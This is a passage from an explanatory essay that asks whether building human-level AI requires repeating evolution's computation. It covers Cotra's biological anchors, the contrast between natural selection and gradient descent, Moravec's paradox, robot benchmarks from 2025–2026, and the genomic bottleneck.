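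A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole rerun would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached a figure close to the lower one by estimating the computation done by nematodes. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning that roughly 10²¹ nematodes are alive at any time, each nervous system does the equivalent of about 10,000 operations per second, and the first animals with neurons lived about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ operations. The close match is partly luck, since each of these inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

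The table compares these totals with some smaller ones. The first and third rows use Cotra's central estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The third row also assumes that ten million of our ancestors were alive at all times, which is surely too many.

| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10²⁴ |
| Largest known AI training run | 5 × 10²⁶ |
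| Brains of all our ancestors since the chimpanzee split | at most 2 × 10³⁶ |
| All nervous systems, from Cotra's inputs | 10⁴¹ |
| All nervous systems, from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The training run was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Epoch AI estimated the figure. Companies seldom publish such numbers, so there may have been larger runs since. Even the least demanding rerun of evolution would take about 200 trillion times as much computing. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, developers would reach the required amount in about 20 years, but the cost would exceed the output of the world economy well before then unless chips became cheaper much faster than they do now.

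A faithful rerun might take even more computation. Sempere objects that Cotra's figure covers the animals' brains but not their environment, which a programmer would also have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists one estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. It also reports a suggestion by the forecaster Ege Erdil that the total should be up to a million times higher to allow for luck. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, an estimate based on Earth's history alone leaves out all the planets where evolution failed to produce it.

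The luck is a problem, for the reasons in the previous section. The simulated world is probably not a serious obstacle, because nothing suggests that molecular detail helps minds evolve. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards reasoning directly would work better than a copy of nature. One reply to Sempere's post suggests that AI systems could instead play fairly simple games for an extremely long time.

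### What the gap means

AI systems write software and prove theorems, though training them took less than a trillionth of the computation in any of these reruns of evolution. Either most of evolution's work was irrelevant to these abilities, or the systems still lack much of what evolution produced.

Some of evolution's work was certainly irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay that attacks Cotra's approach, points out that nematodes account for over 90% of her total, and what went on inside individual worms had no bearing on how people evolved. But a sceptic can leave out the worms and count only our own ancestors since the split from chimpanzees. Their brains could have done up to four billion times as much computing as the largest known training run, and on most accounts the distinctively human abilities evolved in that period.

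The sceptic can therefore accept that algebra and programming needed little of evolution's work and still hold that sustained initiative needs a lot of it. This claim is weaker than premise 4, which was supposed to cover everything that was hard for evolution to produce, but it is easier to test. If agents learn to pursue their own worthwhile projects for months after training runs only ten or a hundred times larger than today's, then the vast amount of work evolution did was no guide to how hard initiative is to produce. The sceptic's position becomes more plausible if agents' test scores keep rising while people still have to choose every project. A later section covers a third explanation for the gap, that AI systems get some of evolution's results without repeating its work, by learning from human text.

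### Why selection is a slow way to find intelligence

If a search wastes most of its computing, the total amount is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Natural selection is a very wasteful way to search for intelligence, because it favours whatever helps organisms reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of the endless race between parasites and immune systems, which involves a lot of selection but doesn't make animals more intelligent. The ability to learn also gives little advantage where most animals die young, since few live long enough to use what they learn.

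Even when selection does favour intelligence, it works slowly, because a species can afford only so many deaths. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how much information selection can add to a genome. Suppose a useful variant starts with one carrier in a thousand and spreads to the whole population. The genome gains

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Meanwhile non-carriers have to die or fail to reproduce, and over the whole process these losses add up to about ln 1,000, or seven times the size of the population. If the species can lose about a fifth of its members in each generation for this reason, the change takes 35 generations. That is 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, the 500 million years since the Cambrian would add about 10⁸ bits, or less than 20 megabytes.

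Robert Worden applied a similar limit to brains in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). Selection has to act on the whole body, so he assigned the brain only a small part of the genetic information a species can gain, a fraction of a bit per generation. He concluded that the designs of the human and chimpanzee brains can differ by at most about 5 kilobytes of genetic information, less than the text of a short magazine article.

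Sex can raise the limit a lot. The physicist David MacKay showed this in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) with a model in which each gene is either good or bad and fitness is the number of good ones. If the less fit half of the young die in every generation, a species that reproduces by copying itself gains about one bit per generation. A sexual species reshuffles its genes, so its young differ much more in how many good ones they have. This spread is proportional to √*G*, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits, and removing the worse half raises the average by nearly as much. If *G* is 100 million, the gain could be around 10,000 bits per generation.

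That is more than 30,000 times Kimura's figure, so these limits depend heavily on the assumptions. MacKay's model strongly favours selection. It assumes that half the young die purely because of their genes, when many die by accident, and that every gene helps or harms independently. Kimura's figure is probably too low for sexual species under strong selection, and MacKay's is probably too high for any real species.

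A small amount of information can be hard to find. A password of twenty random characters is short, but nobody will guess it. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If evolution had simply tried every combination, 10⁴⁰ trials could have settled only about 133 yes-or-no choices. If Earth were the one success among 10²⁴ planets, luck would account for only about 80 more. Selection must have found nearly everything else in steps that each helped at the time, and engineers can hope to follow a path of such steps too. A pessimist can reply that the 80 choices settled by luck might be the ones that matter.

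Natural selection also can't go through a harmful stage to reach a better design. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. This route was short in fish, and the nerve lengthened gradually as necks grew. An engineer would disconnect the nerve and run it straight across, but natural selection can't do this because every intermediate stage has to work in a living animal.

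Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing between these. With their inputs, the rerun needs 15 to 25 orders of magnitude more computing than the largest known training run. So their argument leaves open whether people could evolve a mind on a computer in the foreseeable future, but engineers have mostly chosen a different method.

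### Selection and gradient descent

Engineers call the training algorithm from the first section gradient descent. If *θ* stands for all of a network's adjustable numbers, *L*(*θ*) for the error and *η* for a small step size, each update is

*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

The gradient, ∇*L*, is a list of slopes, one for each of the network's adjustable numbers. Each slope is the rate at which the error would change if that number went up slightly. Calculating the whole list takes only about twice as much computing as running the network, even if the list has a billion entries.

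Random mutation provides no such list. In a network with *n* adjustable numbers, a small random change typically has about 1/√*n* of the effect of an equally large change in the best direction, and half of all random changes make things worse. For a billion numbers, that fraction is about 1/30,000. A breeder would have to test something like a billion variants to learn what a single gradient calculation provides.

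Results in machine learning are mostly consistent with this. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, reports that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best systems, and that human designs usually did better. He still thought researchers should invest more in these algorithms. His reason is close to premise 4. Evolution had run for nearly four billion years before a person's few years of learning, so most of the computation behind human intelligence took place before birth. He also thought intelligence was too complex to design by hand. Since then, language models have improved greatly through larger training runs and better training methods, without anything like a rerun of evolution, which is so far evidence against his view.

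Evolutionary search does much better when the variations aren't random. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go on to the next round. AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply certain small matrices. The language model's role resembles that of Turing's experimenter, who could trace a weakness to its cause and choose a likely remedy.

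Like natural selection, gradient descent follows the slope at the current position, so it can miss better solutions further away. It also works well only if the network gets frequent information about its errors, which pretraining provides at every token. An agent that spends a month trying to start a business may get only one signal of success or failure, at the end. That is about as much information as an animal's death provides to natural selection.

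Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, built this problem into a formula for the computing that training would need:

training operations = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs for each second of its experience, and *P* is the number of adjustable values in it. *K* and *α* describe how the number of training examples grows with *P*. *H* is the horizon length, the average number of seconds of experience needed to determine whether the model did well. Raising *H* from one second to one year multiplies the total by about 30 million. Cotra's median estimates ran from about 10³¹ operations for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones, and *H* was her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that some important abilities might need a horizon of years, because natural selection may have shaped them over generations of that length.

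This is the best case for a limited version of premise 4. Engineers have a huge advantage over evolution at anything they can score every second, but the advantage shrinks as feedback takes longer to arrive. Feedback is especially slow for choosing a project and staying with it for a year. Developers can get feedback sooner by grading intermediate steps, or by training on short tasks and hoping that the skills carry over. Agents have been improving quickly at tasks that take people several hours, so these methods work to some extent, but nobody has yet shown that they work for projects that last months.

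### Knowing what to aim for

Natural selection worked without a definition of intelligence, because animals faced real problems and any kind of cleverness that helped them survive could spread. Engineers have to choose a target, and even a very efficient search won't help if they choose the wrong one.

Engineers also have to choose which designs to search. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an objection by Jennifer Lin that a rerun of evolution would need a range of possible designs as rich as the one evolution explored, and a way to connect those designs to a world. Without these, even 10⁴¹ operations would not guarantee finding a general intelligence. For example, a search through every possible chess program would not find one that can write novels.

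The history of language models gives engineers some reason for confidence. Developers trained the models on a simple target, predicting the next token, and abilities such as reasoning and translation developed without anyone defining them, because they improve the predictions. But developers had no theory for predicting how much this target would produce, and it may not produce every ability. Models learn from text in which many people pursue goals, so they can learn what initiative looks like. It is less clear whether predicting this text also gives them good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing.

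Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare evolution with AI training. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In the comparison, an automated search designs a learning algorithm with almost no human help, as evolution designed the brain's. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they have throughout the history of machine learning. The computer would then use that algorithm to learn, as a brain does in one lifetime. If he is right, the research community plays the role of evolution, and nobody will need to repeat evolution's search.

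In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope also argues that a training run has more in common with a person's learning than with evolution. Evolution changed the brain's learning machinery and basic drives a little in each generation. Each brain then learned an enormous amount during its lifetime, but most of that was lost at death. Gradient descent directly changes the knowledge stored in the model.

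By this measure, AI already has enough computing power. The largest known training run used about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. But children learn much more efficiently from data. A child speaks fluently after hearing perhaps a hundred million words at most, while leading language models train on trillions. Evolution evidently gave children something that helps them learn from little data, although biologists disagree about what it is and how much of it the genome encodes. Developers have made up for this by using far more text. That works where text is plentiful, but there aren't a trillion words of examples of people running a firm from its founding to its close.

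Byrnes and Pope therefore give good reasons to stop using evolution's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP as an estimate of how much computation engineers need. But they don't show that it is easy to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. We can't judge how hard that is from evolution's total, because researchers search so differently from the way evolution did.

### Forecasts from biology

For decades, people have used facts about brains to predict when human-level AI would arrive, with mixed results. Moravec's first forecast, in 1978, failed. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a brain does the equivalent of ten trillion operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers passed it around 2000, about ten years early, and the machine that Shulman and Bostrom used as their yardstick was a thousand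 times faster than Moravec's estimate, but human-level AI did not arrive with either.

*Bio Anchors*, an account of the later dispute over Cotra's forecast, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks Moravec ignored training. In his view, a computer fast enough to run a mind is of little use until somebody finds a mind to run on it, and finding one takes far more computing than running it. Yudkowsky places the computing needed for the search somewhere between that of a human childhood, in which an intelligent system learns as much as it can from its data, and that of evolution, in which blind chance eventually finds things that work. This range is sensible but not much help in predicting dates, since its ends are about 17 orders of magnitude apart.

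Cotra's 2020 forecast did include training. She asked when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six estimates of how much computation this training would take with the methods of 2020. Three combined the size of the brain with short, medium or long horizons, and the others came from the genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. She then weighted the estimates and projected how quickly computing would grow, which gave a median date of around 2050. She gave the evolution estimate, her figure of 10⁴¹, a weight of 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that it served as a soft upper bound, on the assumption that people's methods of search are at least as efficient as natural selection.

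Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* presents his argument that people who don't understand how something works can't get good numbers by averaging several guesses about it. The essay gives the example of an estimate made by multiplying five rough figures. If each is off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one figure is irrelevant to the question, the answer is too. The essay takes the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's method had become disconnected from reality.

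This criticism is fair if the evolution anchor is a guess at what AI will need. It is less fair if the anchor is an upper bound, because counting irrelevant worms only makes the bound more conservative. The bound does depend on the assumption that engineers know what to search through and what to reward, which Lin questioned. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wanted to reduce the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

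The anchors mattered less than Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, on which she had spent little time. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Effective computing is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she expected better algorithms to add about 30% a year, and they added about 200%.

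Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. She suspected that progress on the harder problem of transformative AI would be slower, so she lowered the rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that progress is faster on harder tasks, because the simple improvements run out sooner on easy ones. By the blog's calculation, using only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed her date, since the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

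Corrected versions of the forecast give much earlier dates. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's data into a later model by Tom Davidson, which includes the effect of AI on AI research. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues also report central estimates of around 2030 from updated models of this kind. They warn that modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the date by decades, and that nobody has shown that matching the brain's computing produces general intelligence.

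*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* says that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right. It is too early to judge their dates, because neither 2030 nor 2050 has arrived, and the belief that 2050 is much too late is itself a forecast. Cotra clearly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. We won't know whether her anchors were any good until someone builds the system and reports how much computing it took.

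Some forecasters have stopped using biology to estimate how much computing AI will need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model estimates the computing needed to automate programming from METR's time horizons, which are based on what AI systems have done. Direct measurements haven't made forecasting easy, though. In a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster who works at METR wrote that predictions from 14 January about what AI would be able to do in software engineering by the end of the year seemed "much too conservative" only weeks later.

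## Whether older abilities are harder to build

Premise 4 of the slow-evolution argument can be checked one ability at a time, because abilities evolved at very different times and engineers have tried to reproduce many of them. If what was hard for evolution is hard for engineers, the dates when abilities evolved should help predict which ones machines master first. AI researchers have a rule of thumb based on those dates, but it predicts the opposite order from the sceptic's argument.

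### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems almost on the first try. When researchers then connected more powerful computers to a camera and a mechanical arm, the machine could, with luck, find and pick up a bright block on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot, moved a metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move. It took about five hours to cross a large room.

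Moravec's explanation was that natural selection keeps improving a skill for as long as animals depend on it, so old skills have been refined more than recent ones. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while he believed abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Old skills are also mostly unconscious, so people don't notice how much work they involve and can't explain them to a programmer. He concluded that reasoning seems especially difficult only because people are bad at it.

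Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, gave figures for some of this hidden work. The retina has about a million effective pixels, and its neurons check each one for an edge about ten times a second. A program needs at least 100 calculations for each check, so matching the retina takes

10⁶ pixels × 10 checks per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

and at that point the brain has not yet recognised a single object. A few cogwheels are enough to add up a column of figures.

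Part of the paradox comes from using people as the standard. People see very well but multiply poorly, so a machine needs excellent vision to match them but only mediocre arithmetic. The age of an ability may be a better guide to how good people are at it than to how hard it is to build a useful version. A barcode scanner, for example, detects far less than a cashier can see, but enough to be useful in a shop.

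### Brooks's version

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Brooks (1990) argued from how long different abilities took to evolve. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million, and writing less than 5,000. He inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". That essence, for him, was the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

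Brooks considered another interpretation, that evolution sped up once it had produced symbols, so engineers could start from symbols and skip the rest. He rejected it because robots that planned with symbols performed worse than his own, which he built from simple reactions. His robot Allen had one layer of control that avoided obstacles, another that made it wander, and a third that steered it towards distant places. He thought symbols were of little use to a machine unless sensing and acting tied them to the world.

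His inference from the timeline is weak, because most of those 3.5 billion years passed before there were any animals that could evolve sight or movement, and low oxygen levels may explain much of the wait. Language models are also evidence against his view of symbols, because they became good at programming and mathematics by learning mainly from text, without bodies. People with bodies wrote that text, though, and the next section covers how much AI systems gained from it.

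### Opposite predictions from one timeline

The slow-evolution argument treats a late arrival as a sign of difficulty, while Moravec and Brooks treat it as a sign of ease. They disagree because they measure different stretches of the same history. Let *W* be the time from the first life until an ability appeared, and *R* the time that selection has had to refine it since. For every ability,

*W* + *R* = 3.5 billion years

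Vision took about 3 billion years to appear (*W*) and has existed for about half a billion (*R*). Abstract thought took nearly the whole 3.5 billion years to appear and, on Moravec's estimate, has existed for 100,000 years. The sceptic measures difficulty by *W*, and Moravec measures it by *R*. Since the total is fixed, an ability that seems hard by one measure must seem easy by the other. Adding the two measures would make every ability seem equally hard.

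If creative initiative is a recent human trait, the sceptic should expect it to be among the last abilities engineers build, but Moravec's reasoning implies that it should be fairly easy to build. There are two ways to avoid this contradiction.

An ability that evolved late may depend on older ones. Moravec thought that reasoning works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it, and he later wrote that real creative work owes more to "upwellings from the deep" than to explicit procedure. For example, a geometer's ability to see shapes and symmetries guides her towards a proof. Initiative might likewise be a small addition to much older perception, curiosity and fear, which engineers would have to build first. If so, the sceptic's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason, which is that the abilities beneath initiative are old. But if late abilities always depended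 on old ones, machines without the old ones would fail at the late ones. Chess programs and the language models that write mathematical proofs don't fail, so the dependence isn't general, though it might still hold for initiative.

Alternatively, initiative may itself be old. Well-fed ravens and young mammals start games without prompting, so the urge to begin something probably evolved long before people did. Only the sustained initiative seen in humans looks recent. If so, by Moravec's reasoning, engineers should find a kitten's curiosity harder to reproduce than a scientist's ten-year plan. A sceptic could accept this and argue that machines will lack the basic urge, but would have to give up the claim in premise 2 that initiative is late and rare.

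### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. The result would depend heavily on which tasks the sample included.

Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or measuring how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading an undeciphered script. Narayanan thinks AI researchers mostly ignore these two groups because they find them trivial or hopeless. That leaves tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, like football, and tasks that are the reverse, like searching the web.

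Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four groups, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers overlook nine in ten of the tasks in the two dull groups, 220 tasks remain, and 100 of the 110 that people find easy are hard for AI. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty falls from 0 to −0.82 solely because of which tasks the researchers overlooked.

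The objection about selective attention is a good reason to reject the popular version of Moravec's paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is weaker against Moravec's own claim, which was specifically about perception and movement, because selective attention can't explain why it took decades to build robots that could reliably pick up a teacup.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary story. Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy included STRIPS, a program from around 1970 that planned how a robot should push blocks. Such programs worked only in small worlds with complete rules. Reasoning about real situations takes common sense, which people who believe Moravec's paradox usually count among the hard abilities. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the rest. A sceptical character in the dialogue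 *On logic and generative AI* (2024) similarly doubts that slow, deliberate thinking is easy in itself. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats Gary Marcus's point that some games people find easy are much harder for AI than Go. Her example is charades, which is about as recent an invention as chess.

His best example is vision. People used to cite it as proof of the paradox, but machines' ability to recognise objects rose sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind the neural networks responsible had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out in 1988, but researchers had needed faster chips. Vision's evolutionary age did not change over that period, so it can't explain the sudden improvement.

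*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) proposes an indirect way to test the evolutionary explanation. If natural selection has had a long time to perfect an ability, people should differ little in it, as they do in basic movement and touch. The spread in human performance could therefore be used to estimate an ability's evolutionary age. But people may also walk about equally well because everybody practises every day, so a small spread doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is old.

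### Seven abilities

The table compares seven abilities. The ages are approximate, and the last two columns are rough judgements.

| Ability | Age in years | What machines have achieved | Training data | Checking results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Over 500 million | Sorted photographs about as well as a trained person (2015) | Plentiful | Easy with labelled pictures |
| Walking and running | 370 million on land, about 6 million upright | Beat the human half-marathon record (2026) | Cheap to simulate | Easy |
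| Grasping | 60 million for primate hands | Still well below people (2026) | Scarce | Easy, but touch is hard to simulate |
| Speech | At least 200,000 | Transcribed phone calls as well as professionals (2016) | Plentiful | Easy with transcripts |
| Proof | 2,500 | Novice level (1956), gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad (2025) | Plentiful | Easy for formal proofs |
| Chess | 1,500 | Beat the world champion (1997) | Little needed | Immediate |
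| Household work | A mixture | Completed about two-fifths of simulated jobs (2026) | Scarce | Slow in real homes |

If Moravec was right, machines should have matched people at the youngest abilities first. Leaving out household work, which combines old and new skills, we can compare that order with the actual one using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1))

*n* is the number of abilities and *d* is the difference between an ability's predicted and actual place in the order. A perfect match gives a *ρ* of 1, and no relationship gives about 0. If we date proof from when programs reached expert level, *ρ* is 0.31, and a random order would score at least that high more than a quarter of the time. If we date it from 1956, when the program Logic Theorist found proofs at a novice's level, *ρ* rises to 0.54. We can't tell from six hand-picked abilities whether older ones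 are harder to build, but *ρ* depends a lot on the level of performance we choose.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Running and grasping are both very old abilities, but robots have improved at them at very different rates. WAM's *Humanoid robot shatters human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a robot steering itself finished the half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57:20. The previous year's winner took 2 hours 40 minutes, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). Teams could pick up robots that fell, and BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) notes that even the winner needed help after a crash near the finish. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final*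 (2026) reports that another robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

Manual skill is further behind. *Behavior-Skill* (2026) divides 50 simulated household jobs into 34 kinds of skill and finds that robot-control models persistently fail at the skills that involve a lot of physical contact. Vision is uneven too. On *Robobench* (2025), the best model scored 67 out of 100 for perception overall, but no model scored above 54 for understanding the robot's own view.

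The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests simulated robots on whole jobs, such as cooking a meal. Each job has a list of conditions, and a robot's score is the share it satisfies. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 on 50 jobs. The 2026 challenge had 100 jobs and a tighter time limit. The second-place system, described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), scored 0.615 and completed 41.2% of attempts in full.

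The new jobs don't explain much of this rise. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), by the 2025 winners, reports that their new model scored 0.371 on the original 50 jobs and 0.392 on all 100. That implies about 0.41 on the added jobs, so they were only slightly easier for this model. Reliability is a bigger problem than range. In its developers' own tests, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed 88 of the 100 jobs at least once but succeeded in only 45.4% of attempts.

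Larchenko and colleagues also let a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 jobs, using tools for looking and moving. After practising, the agent scored 0.639 and their specialised model scored 0.108. They picked these jobs because the agent did better on them, so the gap may not hold for the average job. Brooks had expected reasoning to become simple once machines could sense and act, but here a model known for reasoning helped a robot to act. The method is slow, though. A similar system that He and colleagues describe needed over 400 minutes per job, including preparation, while people controlling the simulated robot took about six.

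Real homes are a harder test. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 homes they had not encountered in training, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour, they completed it in 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own results and that independent experts have not reviewed them.

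### Data and checking as better predictors

Figure says it kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same in both versions. Bed-making was equally old in both cases, so its age can't explain why success rose sixfold. If the result holds up, a shortage of data explains much of what looked like an inherent difficulty. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company tried to buy recordings but found them inadequate, so it built an app through which more than 44,000 people a week now contribute.

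How easily results can be checked also affects how hard an ability is to build. Software can detect immediately whether a chess program has won or a simulated robot has fallen over. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for walking and balance that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The controller learned from over 1,000 hours of human movement and from trial and error in simulation. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning is harder than chess because no AI system can write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on each.

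Neither plentiful data nor easy checking is enough alone. Computers have been able to check formal proofs since about 1970, but AI systems became expert at proof only decades later, after learning from huge amounts of text. Together, the two factors fit how hard the seven abilities have been to build better than age does. The amount of data and the ease of checking can also change, which helps explain why progress in vision and running came so suddenly.

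An ability's age may still matter indirectly. Mathematicians write out their proofs, but hardly anybody writes down how to grip a wet towel, because people do it without knowing how. Machines therefore have little text about old abilities to learn from. This is a weaker claim than Moravec's. Recordings of people at work can make up for some of the missing text.

By these two measures, choosing worthwhile goals should be hard for AI whether the ability is old or recent. Feedback on such choices is slow, and published work rarely includes the projects that people considered and dropped. Developers could, however, start recording how researchers choose between projects.

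## Whether AI can inherit what evolution and culture produced

Language models learn from text written by people who already had evolved brains and years of schooling. Optimists conclude that AI can skip much of the history on which premise 4 of the slow-evolution argument relies. Sceptics reply that a model trained this way copies the results of human thought without acquiring the capacity that produced them. Animals also begin with an inheritance, and both claims are easier to judge after looking at what evolution gives a newborn.

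### What a newborn inherits

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. His examples include colts, which can walk within hours of birth, and spiders, which hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

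The human genome can't contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To specify which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

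That is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold, even if every base pair described the brain. (Zador says at least a million times, which is slightly more than his figures give.) The nematode *C. elegans* does not have this problem, because a full list of its roughly 7,000 connections would fit into a few kilobytes.

The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it must hold rules for building a brain that can learn. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can wire up billions of cells, though that particular rule would not produce a capable brain. Learning then supplies the details. Young rats form a map in the brain the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each rat has to learn its own surroundings.

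Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful, because a genome too small to store the answer to every problem has to store rules that work for many problems. The quite similar wiring of the visual and auditory parts of the cortex fits this idea. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops it with two nested loops, an inner one for learning and an outer one for evolution, and argues that encoding a neural circuit in a small genome favours simple, reusable patterns.

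AI developers have no such bottleneck, because they can copy every adjustable number in a trained network into its successor. A model with 70 billion of these numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. An AI system can therefore inherit far more information than a baby does, but much of that information may be particular knowledge rather than general rules for learning.

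The figure of 0.75 gigabytes also understates what a baby inherits. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) points out that the genome doesn't encode how proteins fold into their working shapes. Folding depends on physics and on the chemistry of a living cell, which the baby gets from its mother. An engineer who had only the genome would lack much of what turns it into a brain.

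Zador concluded that only a machine structured like a brain could match people's abilities. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models, which don't much resemble a brain, have since become fluent and good at mathematics, so he was wrong about those abilities. Another of his examples, loading a dishwasher, is still difficult for robots.

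### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear perhaps 10 million words a year, or 100 million by about the age of ten. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, and a child would need 2.7 million years to hear them all. Many companies no longer publish how many tokens they train their best models on.

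Current training clearly gets much less out of each word than a child does, but children don't learn from 100 million words alone. They also see and touch the things people talk about, ask questions, and start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. The child and the model also end up knowing different things. Qwen3, for example, covers 119 languages and dialects and can write software, which ten-year-olds generally can't do.

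Models can learn grammar from much less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words. The best entries in the first year did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Models may therefore use most of the extra text to learn about the world and how to reason, much of which children learn without text.

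The gap matters less for competition with people than it seems to, because developers train a model once and can then copy it as often as they like. It matters more in work that has left few records. For example, a new employee can learn the habits of an unusual firm in a few weeks.

### Karpathy's ghosts and Sutton's squirrels

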